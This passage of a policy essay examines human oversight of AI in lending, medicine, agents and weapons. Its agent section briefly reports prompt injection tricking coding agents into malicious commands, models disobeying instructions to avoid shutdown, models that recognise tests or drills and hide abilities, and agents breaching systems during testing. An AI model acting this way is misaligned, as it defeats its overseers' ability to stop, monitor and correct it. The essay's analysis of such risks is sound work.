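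That experiment compared people with a machine, whereas Guterres wants people to oversee one. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested something closer to his proposal. They gave a randomly chosen half of a large group of lenders a slider to adjust a machine's credit scores. Lenders with more discretion reduced their credit risk further, according to a later summary by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. The benefit was largest for private clients without social media accounts, about whom the machine probably had less information.

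Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company let AI decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought people back, partly because a cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky customers more. The AI uses over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons. Few other examples of human oversight in the research meet the conditions of authority, time and information as well.

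The researchers compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. On average, the officers added value, but results varied widely between loans. They did better when they recorded facts that are hard to put into a database, such as support from a borrower's family or the story behind a lawsuit. They did worse when they came from the same town as the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at peak hours or around national holidays.

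When the company began to judge loan officers on the quality as well as the number of their loans, the officers made better use of what they had learned, but fatigue and distrust of the algorithm did more damage than before. These are correlations within one company, and the AI's profits are hypothetical. The study measured only approved loans, so it cannot show how many good applicants the officers turned away.

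Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which Tian Lu and colleagues varied whether loan evaluators could see the factors behind an accurate algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators who could see them did not overrule the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to overrule, especially when its reasons seemed to contradict each other. Working with the algorithm, the evaluators rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted. However, too much disagreement made decisions worse.

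More human involvement does not always make decisions fairer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines a system that shows the lender a yellow flag when a prediction is uncertain. The lender may then overrule the model and approve a good applicant from a group on which the model has little data, but may also refuse someone whom the model would have accepted. If such refusals fall mainly on members of a protected group, that group is worse off than it would be with the model alone.

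### When checking every decision adds errors

A competent reviewer can make an accurate system worse. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI makes 10,000 loan decisions, 9,500 right and 500 wrong, and a person then reviews every one.

The reviewers correct 40 per cent of the 500 errors, which leaves 300. They also overturn 3 per cent of the correct decisions, which adds 285 errors and brings the total to 585. The reviewers are far more likely to overturn a wrong decision than a right one, but there are so many more right decisions that they introduce more errors than they correct.

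Review leaves the total number of errors unchanged when the reviewers create as many errors as they remove. They remove 200, so they can overturn up to 200 of the 9,500 correct decisions, or about 2.1 per cent, without increasing total errors. In general, if the AI's error rate is *e* and the reviewers correct a share *f* of its errors, they can overturn at most a share *fe* / (1 − *e*) of its correct decisions without increasing total errors. This limit falls as the AI improves.

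| AI errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors corrected at 40% | Break-even rate for overturning correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 800 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 4.4% |
| 500 | 200 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 40 | 0.4% |

This fits the trials fairly well. The judge in Wisconsin could often disagree with a crude formula and still do better than it, but doctors and lenders working with a more accurate system can make far fewer mistaken corrections before they do worse than the system. A rule that requires the same review of every system will therefore help most when the AI is inaccurate, and may lead to worse decisions when it is accurate.

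The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If the reviewers mostly correct wrongful refusals, and a bank considers each of those twice as bad as an error the reviewers introduce, the break-even rate doubles to 4.2 per cent and the 3 per cent in the example becomes acceptable.

Choosing which cases to review can matter more than how well people review them. Suppose the AI marks 2,000 of its 10,000 decisions as uncertain, and these contain 300 of its 500 errors. Reviewers who see only these cases, and are as accurate as before, correct 120 errors and create 51, so the total falls from 500 to 431. They also have five times as long for each case, which should improve their results further.

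The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reached a similar view in July. It found that adding a human reviewer, whether throughout the work or only at the end, "does not automatically improve outcomes". It advised assigning people to tasks that involve high uncertainty, a lot of context or ethical judgement, or that no machine can verify yet. The Panel was discussing AI agents, but its finding is consistent with the evidence from courts, clinics and banks. Guterres's July rule covers "every" high-stakes decision, even those with little uncertainty, so it would assign reviewers to different decisions than the Panel's advice would.

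The Panel's advice also needs qualifying, because difficulty alone is a poor reason to hand a case to a person. On car loans, people did worst on the complicated cases, where an official might most want a person to take over. The Chinese loan officers were useful because they could ask an applicant about something the AI did not know.

The Panel also observed that nobody has yet turned oversight into a measurable requirement. Counting how often reviewers overrule the machine is misleading. In the first version of the example, reviewers overturned 485 decisions but were wrong in 285 of them. Sánchez warns that a rate near zero is equally ambiguous, because reviewers may be careless or the model may be accurate. A bank could learn more by mixing in old cases with known outcomes and counting both the errors reviewers catch and the good decisions they overturn.

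### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight of high-risk systems a legal requirement, although the main duties do not apply yet. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

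Article 14 is much more precise than Guterres's phrase but less demanding in one respect, because it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Monitoring may be enough where it suits the risk. The law covers authority, information and competence well, but it sets no minimum time per case and does not require evidence that the overseers catch errors. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI critically and still followed bad advice, so awareness of automation bias may achieve little by itself. Sánchez points out that an organisation can satisfy a rule about a "human in the loop" by having someone countersign recommendations without examining them.

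When Guterres spoke in February, the Act's duties for the high-risk uses it lists, including credit scoring and some AI for courts, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for high-risk AI built into products that have their own safety laws, including most medical devices with AI, by a year to 2 August 2028. Other laws, including those on medical devices and data protection, still apply in the meantime.

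The delay leaves people without a protection the EU had promised them. The present text would allow many forms of oversight that do not work, so the delay could also improve that protection if regulators and companies use the time to test which forms do. The amendment does not require them to do this testing.

### Dignity and legitimacy

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it serves purposes besides accuracy. Someone facing prison has an interest in being heard by a person who can understand an explanation, feel the weight of the decision and show mercy. Courts also need people to accept their authority, and a defendant may reasonably accept a sentence from a judge appointed by law but not from a program a company sold to the court. On this view, even a perfectly accurate machine should not sentence anyone. A human decision-maker can also answer for the result, which is part of the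 separate question of how people can challenge a decision.

This argument, like the one about value judgements, is stronger for sentencing than for eye scans, where most patients mainly want the right answer. Lending falls in between, because a refused loan can end a family's plans, but few people consider it an insult when a bank uses arithmetic to decide.

Human oversight protects dignity only if the reviewer has time to consider each case. Someone who signs a hundred recommendations an hour does not, so oversight that is too rushed to catch errors usually fails on dignity as well. It may be worse than open automation, because it leads defendants and borrowers to believe that someone considered their case when nobody did.

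Protecting dignity through human oversight does not always reduce accuracy. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank in which a human banker had the final say over AI investment advice. The results went against the common worry that people will override good advice inefficiently. In Wisconsin, keeping the judge did not reduce accuracy either.

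In the illustrative bank, reviewing every file leads to 85 more wrong decisions per 10,000, and applicants gain little dignity from a stranger's quick look at their papers. A half-hour conversation with a loan officer gives them a better reason to accept the added risk of error. It may also reduce that risk, because the officer can learn things that were not in the model's data.

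## Accountability and the right to challenge a decision

A loan officer's review happens before the bank decides, but Guterres also wanted people to be protected afterwards. In New Delhi he said that responsibility must never be "outsourced to an algorithm", and that people must be able to understand a decision, challenge it and get answers. He presented this as one demand, but a law can grant one part of it without the rest.

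### Four parts of accountability

Suppose a bank's software refuses a shopkeeper a loan. Her credit file wrongly shows that she has nearly reached her credit card limit, and the software counted this against her.

A person who has been refused something may want an explanation, which is an account of what led to the refusal. She may also want contestation, a procedure for disputing the refusal in which someone with the power to change it must review it. Answerability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to justify the decision, either to her or to a regulator. A printed form can list the factors that counted, but only a person or an organisation can defend using them or admit a mistake. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty.

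The shopkeeper could have any one of these without the others. The bank could tell her in writing that her card balance was too high but give her no way to complain. Its appeals desk could re-examine her file and refuse her again without giving a reason. A director could meet her and defend the lending policy but decline to discuss or reopen her file. Or the bank could pay her a fixed sum because it relied on inaccurate data, but explain nothing and leave the refusal in place.

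Guterres's "understand", "challenge" and "get answers" correspond to explanation, contestation and answerability. He did not mention compensation or penalties, although a duty to answer is weak if a bad answer has no consequences. This shopkeeper most needs an explanation, because she cannot correct an entry she does not know about. A borrower whose data are accurate but who thinks the bank's policy is unfair would benefit more from someone having to defend the policy.

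### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for what they do. We normally hold people responsible for an outcome only if they understood what they were doing well enough and could control it. A machine that learns from experience changes its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. Matthias concluded that blaming either would be unfair, so societies must give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

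His argument works best for a single surprising outcome, such as the software's refusal of this shopkeeper, which perhaps nobody at the bank could have foreseen. But the bank could foresee that the software would refuse some good customers, could have estimated how many, and chose to use it anyway. The bank had knowledge and control when it made that choice, even if it had neither in her case.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had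 to fly the aircraft themselves.

Blame can be shared between the person supervising a machine and the company that deploys it. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with a bicycle. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone and so was partly to blame. But investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, and people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs their help.

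Guterres's July rule that humans must "decide — and answer" could create more of these cases if the person who signs off on a decision must answer for it. In the medical experiments, even experienced doctors missed many of the machine's mistakes. A hospital that disciplined them for this would be punishing a weakness it should have planned for.

The usual reply to both Matthias and Elish is that the law can make the developer or the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) pay even if no individual is to blame, and regardless of what the reviewer did, as employers already pay for many of their employees' mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected almost exactly the excuse that Guterres wants to rule out. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and the airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate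 legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

This reply is convincing about who should pay, but it leaves some problems. The developer knows how the model works, while the bank chooses which scores are too low for a loan, so a law that targets only one of them may hold the wrong one liable. The victim must also have suffered a loss that the law recognises. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a refused loan. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier to prove other claims over AI. A bank that treats compensation as an ordinary business cost can also pay it for years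 without justifying its decisions.

### Europe's rights to contest and to know

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to what Guterres asked for. Since 2018 it has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Companies can still automate such decisions when a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, but they must then let the person ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it easier to automate decisions needed for a contract.

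In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a person who was refused a loan after the lender received a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighted the data, which it considered a trade secret, and maintained that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions. Without the ruling, both companies could avoid explaining a refusal, because the bureau could say it had made no decision and the lender could say it did not know how the score worked.

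SCHUFA's defence took the same form as Guterres's statement that machines can inform but humans must decide. The court responded by examining how much influence the machine had in practice.

But the word "solely" in Article 22 brings Guterres's demand for human oversight into conflict with his demand for a right to challenge decisions. If a loan officer has real influence over the outcome, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the borrower loses the right to contest it under Article 22. A bank that introduces meaningful human oversight therefore has fewer obligations to its customers under this article than a bank that lets the software decide, although regulators do not accept a token signature as human involvement.

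In February 2025 the court ruled on how much companies must explain. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. Both rulings still stand.

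Article 86 of the AI Act would partly close the gap left by the word "solely". It gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even when a person made the final choice. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not add a right to appeal. The Act's high-risk rules have been delayed, so the shopkeeper cannot in practice rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

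### Reasons for refusal in the United States and India

American borrowers have had a right to know why they were refused credit since 1976, long before banks used machine learning. A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice with the principal reasons, whether a person or a machine decided. The right therefore doesn't depend, as it does in Europe, on whether the decision was "solely" automated. As America's Credit Unions explained in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the lender cannot merely cite its internal standards or a failing credit score.

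The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation requires that the reasons a lender gives "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The bureau also considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help. The notice gives people no right to a new decision, though a separate law lets them dispute errors in their credit reports.

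In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB made clear that lenders who use complex algorithms must still meet the notice requirement by giving accurate reasons. It withdrew this guidance in May 2025, but the requirement remains in force, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) pointed out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

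A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 matters more. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), it ends liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for disparate impact, meaning neutral-looking practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage. Opponents have asked a federal court to strike it down. Under this rule, a borrower may learn from a notice which factor counted, show that it puts women at a disadvantage, and still have no claim under that Act unless the lender treated women differently on purpose.

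India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people the right to see and correct their data and to complain, but no right to an explanation of an automated decision or to human review. It also requires organisations to keep data accurate if they are likely to use it to make a decision about a person. Under rules published in November 2025, these provisions take effect in May 2027. Fines can reach 2.5 billion rupees, but they go to the state rather than the person harmed.

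Banking rules fill part of the gap. The Reserve Bank of India requires banks to give rejected applicants the main reasons in writing. Since 2024, lenders and credit bureaus have also had to pay 100 rupees a day when they take more than 30 days to resolve a complaint about credit data. An Indian shopkeeper with a wrong card balance could therefore get a reason, a correction and perhaps some compensation, but she could not insist on learning what part the software had played. In 2025 a committee set up by the Reserve Bank recommended that lenders remain accountable for AI decisions however automated they are, but its recommendations are not binding.

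### Whether explanations expose an error

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in July that many systems that make decisions about people are too hard to explain, which impedes access to justice and effective remedies. Better explanations would help only if people could use them to find what went wrong.

An accurate list of reasons can leave out the one the borrower most needs to know. Shanklin and colleagues examined a method that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing adverse-action notices. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in their risk scores among the factors. To do this, it changes the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

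A hypothetical applicant has four problems. Late payments add 3 to the risk score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high card use add 4, but only when both are present. If the problems are changed one at a time, changing the first of these two removes the whole 4. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets an average of 2.

| Factor | Share under the bank's method | Fall in risk score if only this factor changes |
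|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If this applicant were the shopkeeper, she would have no reason to check her card balance, although correcting it would help her more than fixing either listed problem.

Ranking factors by the last column would not always work either. If a model adds a single penalty when either of two problems is present, an applicant with both gains nothing by fixing only one, so neither would appear in the notice. Longer notices would help in both cases, despite the bureau's doubts about listing more than four reasons. The kind of explanation the EU court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case would also help, because the shopkeeper would learn that a lower card balance would have changed the result.

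### Whether explanations expose discrimination

Lawmakers hoped that adverse-action notices would also discourage discrimination, because a lender who has to give reasons would find it harder to hide a discriminatory one. In *Discrimination Exposed?* (2025), which the Scientific Panel cites, Julian Skirzynski, David Danks and Berk Ustun tested a related assumption, that people can use explanations to tell which of a model's predictions are discriminatory. They found that people cannot reliably do this.

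More detail can even make things worse. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7 per cent of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time. They showed 83 people the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw little more than each candidate's profile and the prediction, a second also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus charts and similar candidates.

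Everything on the screen was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender, and nobody worked this out. People who saw the most detail agreed with the model 83 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent in the other groups, and trusted it more than those who saw the least. Correll and colleagues had deliberately left out the measures that would have exposed the model's rule. The experiment therefore shows how a company could mislead people with accurate information, but it doesn't show that an honest explanation is useless.

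There is good evidence that honest explanations can help people notice when a model is biased. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran a series of studies on loan decision models with 818 people who had no expertise in machine learning. Their charts showed how much each factor had pushed the decision towards yes or no. People who understood a biased model better were more likely to notice the bias and trusted the model less. Explicitly stating the size of each factor's effect modestly improved detection.

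*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal et al., 2023) found that explanations helped people notice bias when a model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used a proxy for one, as a postcode can be for race. This is a problem for borrowers because lenders generally may not use race or sex to refuse credit, but a model that avoids them can still discriminate through proxies.

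Experts do not necessarily do better than customers. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI's advice as often as a fair one's. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) argued in *From Explaining to Diagnosing* that explanations can help diagnose bias only if organisations provide them and the audience has the resources to use them. A consumer group with a statistician and a thousand notices, for example, is better placed to diagnose bias than a borrower with a single notice.

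Even a perfect explanation of one decision usually omits the comparison that would reveal discrimination. A woman who learns that a bank rejected her because of her short credit history cannot tell whether it accepted men with equally short ones. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) makes a similar point about European law, which requires customers to first show some evidence of indirect discrimination even though they can hardly discover it.

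Lenders can make that comparison themselves, because they hold everyone's data. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) draws on interviews with 35 practitioners to describe how American lenders check for discrimination, including by testing their models. The interviews left out smaller institutions and state regulators, and legal caution may have made some accounts incomplete, so they are weak evidence of how well the tests work. The new federal rule gives lenders less reason to run such tests. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), when the bureau enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it will no longer use the statistical analyses that reveal unintended bias.

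Even a good test across thousands of loans would probably miss one wrong card balance. The shopkeeper would still need an explanation that identifies the wrong balance and someone at the bank who is required to correct it.

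## Human control over AI agents

An AI agent may take thousands of steps to finish one job, with no obvious point at which a person should step in. A loan refusal, by contrast, is a single decision that someone at the bank can stop beforehand or reopen afterwards.

Suppose a hospital closes a clinic and has an agent move 2,000 appointments. For each patient, the agent reads the record, finds a free slot, changes the booking, writes to the patient and updates the file. That makes 10,000 steps. If a clerk took 20 seconds to approve each one, the checking would take nearly 56 hours. The agent might finish the job in one hour, so the hospital would either lose most of the benefit or end up with a clerk who clicks "approve" without reading.

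Even a careful clerk would miss some of the harm when approving changes one at a time. Moving an appointment back by two weeks is harmless for most patients. But if the agent does this three times to a patient with suspected cancer as slots fill up, that patient waits an extra six weeks, even though each change looked reasonable.

METR (2026) reported in June that agents can already complete tasks that would take people weeks on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which they recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. On the day of Guterres's speech, Bengio told another session of the summit that agents can run for long periods, use login details and the internet, and interact with each other, all with less human oversight, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). When one agent directs others, a person who approves the directing agent's steps may not see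 any of the steps the other agents take.

### What a "technical reality" would require

To control an AI agent, people would need, at a minimum, limits on what it may do, a way to see what it does, a dependable way to stop it, a way to reverse its effects, and a named person responsible for it. An organisation can measure all five, although some of the measurements are weaker than they look.

The hospital could limit its agent by instructing it never to move cancer patients, or by giving it an account that cannot change their bookings. Nobody can guarantee that the agent will obey the instruction, but the restricted account would block the changes even if it disobeyed, provided that the booking software has no gaps. Outsiders can also redirect an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited research in which attackers used this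 method to trick widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

Testers can measure how well limits on an agent work by counting how often it tries to exceed them per 1,000 tasks, both in ordinary use and under attack, and how many of those attempts the software blocks. They should also record how serious each attempt was. METR rates incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. The Scientific Panel wants explicit criteria for when an agent must defer to a person. Testers could include cases that meet those criteria and count how often the agent hands them to a person.

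An AI agent that passes every test may still commit violations at work. If it completes *n* independent test tasks without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 per cent confidence level. An agent with 1,000 clean tests could therefore commit up to about 30 violations a year at a hospital that gives it 10,000 tasks annually. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests. These figures assume that the agent behaves the same way at work as in tests, which is doubtful for models that can detect when they are being tested.

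Visibility requires a complete record of what the agent did, kept where the agent cannot alter it, and a way to find the few entries that matter. Suppose that 10 of the hospital agent's 10,000 steps are harmful, and that monitoring software flags 9 of them along with 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The clerk then has about 109 steps to examine, which would take less than four hours at two minutes each. As with human reviewers, the hospital can plant mistakes to measure the detection rate, and it should also measure how long the software takes to flag them. The hospital will learn little from this test about kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

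Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which could show why an agent did something. The Panel considers this promising, but only if people can read the reasoning and it faithfully reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

A dependable way to stop an agent must not rely on its cooperation, because models in laboratory experiments have disobeyed instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The hospital can cut off the agent's access to the booking system instead of asking it to stop. In unannounced drills, it can measure the time between the order to stop and the last action by the agent or any other agents it has started. An agent that takes 10,000 steps an hour will take more than 800 in five minutes, so a stop that seems quick to a manager may still be too slow. The drills should also check what the agent leaves unfinished, since stopping it partway through rescheduling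 could leave a patient with no appointment.

Who can stop an agent depends partly on who holds the model. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can switch it off without asking anyone, but the developer cannot stop a criminal's copy. The developer of a proprietary model can withdraw access from everyone. According to the Scientific Panel, outsiders have no control over a proprietary model, although a hospital that uses one can still disconnect its own systems from it.

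Some effects remain after an agent stops. The hospital could rehearse restoring its bookings from a backup and record what share of the agent's changes it can undo and how long this takes. It cannot recall a letter already sent to a patient. Other changes become irreversible with time. The hospital can rebook a cancelled scan today, but if a tumour grows in the meantime, rebooking will not undo the harm. Human approval is most useful for steps that nobody can undo, and there may be few enough of these for a person to consider each one properly.

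Finally, someone has to be responsible for the agent. The Panel warned that agents can cause harm "without an identifiable human in the loop". An auditor could pick past actions at random, ask the hospital who was responsible for each, and check that this person had the authority and the means to limit or stop the agent. Without that last check, the hospital could easily name a clerk who would take the blame but could not have limited or stopped the agent.

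An agent that does nothing would pass all of these tests, so testers also need to report how much useful work it completes. They need to test the agent with the tools, data and staff it will work with. The Panel reached the same conclusion about evaluation in general, because a model that is harmless in a chat window may do damage once it has access to a booking system.

### What the Scientific Panel found missing

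In a preliminary report in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that human oversight of agents is not yet a measurable requirement "with concrete expectations for intervention, reversibility and accountability", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The panel proposed no measurements in the report.

Regulators and standards bodies could start to close the gap in measurement with existing knowledge, for example by setting a maximum time for stopping a hospital's agent or requiring a yearly drill. Developing reliable methods still requires research. The Panel found that current oversight does not adequately cover models that hide their abilities or intentions, and it expects mature tools for studying models' internal workings only in the medium term.

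The research problem also limits what the measurements can prove. An agent might stop promptly in every drill because it recognises drills, which would give the hospital an excellent record and false confidence. Controls that work without the agent's cooperation, such as restricted accounts, are therefore preferable. Measurement is still worth doing now, because most organisations would first find ordinary faults, such as a forgotten password that still gives the agent access.

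In September, after AI agents had breached another company's systems during testing, the Panel found no assurance that people can reliably keep agents under control, according to its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

### METR's review of Anthropic

The risk of disaster can be low even without reliable control. METR's best guess in October was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the models of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, was low as of July 2026. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they agreed with the company's rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

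They considered Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of its report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A veto is still a bad arrangement for an independent check, because readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review.

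Limited capability is a protection, but it shrinks as models improve. In 2025 Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models at "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026.

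METR had much more access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If the rating is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, Anthropic will need better evidence about its safeguards before its models become much stronger.

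These reviews concern catastrophes at one company. They provide almost no evidence about whether a hospital can trust its scheduling agent, which could do serious harm even if it couldn't cause anything close to a catastrophe.

### A goal or an overclaim

Guterres seems to have promised only to work towards human control that does not yet exist. "Our goal is to make human control a technical reality," he said, according to RTÉ. Such a goal can guide research and standards. Researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 agreed on priorities for safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated the previous year's list partly because companies were deploying more capable autonomous agents. Guterres cannot take credit for that work, which began in 2025, but it shows that his goal matches what safety researchers want to achieve.

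Guterres's promise of human control could be called an overclaim because he did not indicate that nobody knew how to achieve it. He made the promise at the end of an argument that better facts lead to better guardrails, as if the same work would produce control. But the Scientific Panel cannot invent the missing methods. Sood, speaking on the same stage, was more candid about what the technology cannot do yet.

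The modest reading fits the speech better, but the goal is too vague to give much guidance. Guterres set no date and no test, so no result could count as failure. A rule that every agent in a public hospital must stop within ten seconds would be much less inspiring, but engineers could work towards it and inspectors could check it.

Whether the promise is realistic also depends on the agent. Existing methods are enough for a hospital to control an agent that may only reschedule routine appointments. But in February researchers did not know how to keep the promise for an agent that runs whole computers and directs other agents, and they still don't.

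Developers could also keep the promise by building less autonomous systems. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argued for this, and opposed in particular systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. It held that semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks. But much of an agent's value comes from working quickly without supervision, and the Panel expects significant economic and scientific benefits from that. The hospital would still lose little by withholding cancer bookings from its agent, since routine appointments make up most of the work. Software developers would lose more, because an agent that has to ask before running its own code would be much less useful.

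### Weapons and nuclear decisions

Guterres has called for human control over weapons as well as in hospitals and banks. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that governments must keep human control over the use of force, and that decisions on nuclear weapons "must rest with humans – not machines", as Mishra reported in *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*. He also called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and for a binding treaty by 2026. In Geneva in July 2026 he appealed for worldwide controls as powerful chips designed for civilian use moved to the battlefield, according to Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). He was still asking for the treaty in late November 2026.

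Guterres's rule that humans must decide suits a nuclear launch better than an AI agent's work, because a launch is a single decision with an obvious moment for a person to refuse. But a leader with only minutes to decide may depend on a machine's warning that missiles are coming, so the rule does not remove the danger of a false alarm.

Autonomous weapons are a harder case because nobody can reverse a death and an enemy may jam the radio link an operator needs to stop the weapon. Control therefore depends heavily on limits set in advance, such as where, for how long and against what the weapon may be used. A ban on weapons "without human control" would also need to define control. If an officer who approves a target every few seconds counts as in control, the ban would permit most of what Guterres wants to prohibit.

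Guterres's argument that machines should not decide whom to kill is a moral judgement, so it does not depend on scientific evidence. Whether an officer really controls a particular weapon is a factual question, but the Scientific Panel is not allowed to study it because its mandate excludes military AI. A defence ministry that buys an agent built on a commercial model can read the Panel's findings about the civilian version, but the Panel cannot assess what happens when the ministry connects the agent to a weapon.

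## Incompatible rules and shared tests: fragmentation and interoperability

Suppose India and France both require hospitals to be able to stop an AI agent within ten seconds, but India counts from when a manager gives the order and France from when the software receives it. A developer that passes the test in one country would have to repeat it in the other. In New Delhi, Guterres called for common tests to end this kind of duplication.

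Guterres expected a patchwork of policies and technical standards to raise costs, weaken safety and widen divides, and concluded that countries should align their tests, whatever laws they choose. This conclusion follows only if differences in testing cause much of the harm, because aligning tests will not remove harm caused by differences in law.

### Four levels of agreement

Countries can agree about AI at four levels. They can share a vocabulary, so that "AI agent" or "deepfake" means the same thing everywhere. They can share a test method, which sets the tasks, conditions and grading. They can share a threshold, the result a system must reach. And they can share law, which determines whose systems must be tested, what happens if they fail, and what else sellers must do.

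The shared benchmarks in Guterres's start-up example would standardize only the test method, leaving each country to set its own thresholds and laws. Similarly, two countries can use the same thermometer but close their schools at different temperatures. Sharing a test method does, however, require some common vocabulary.

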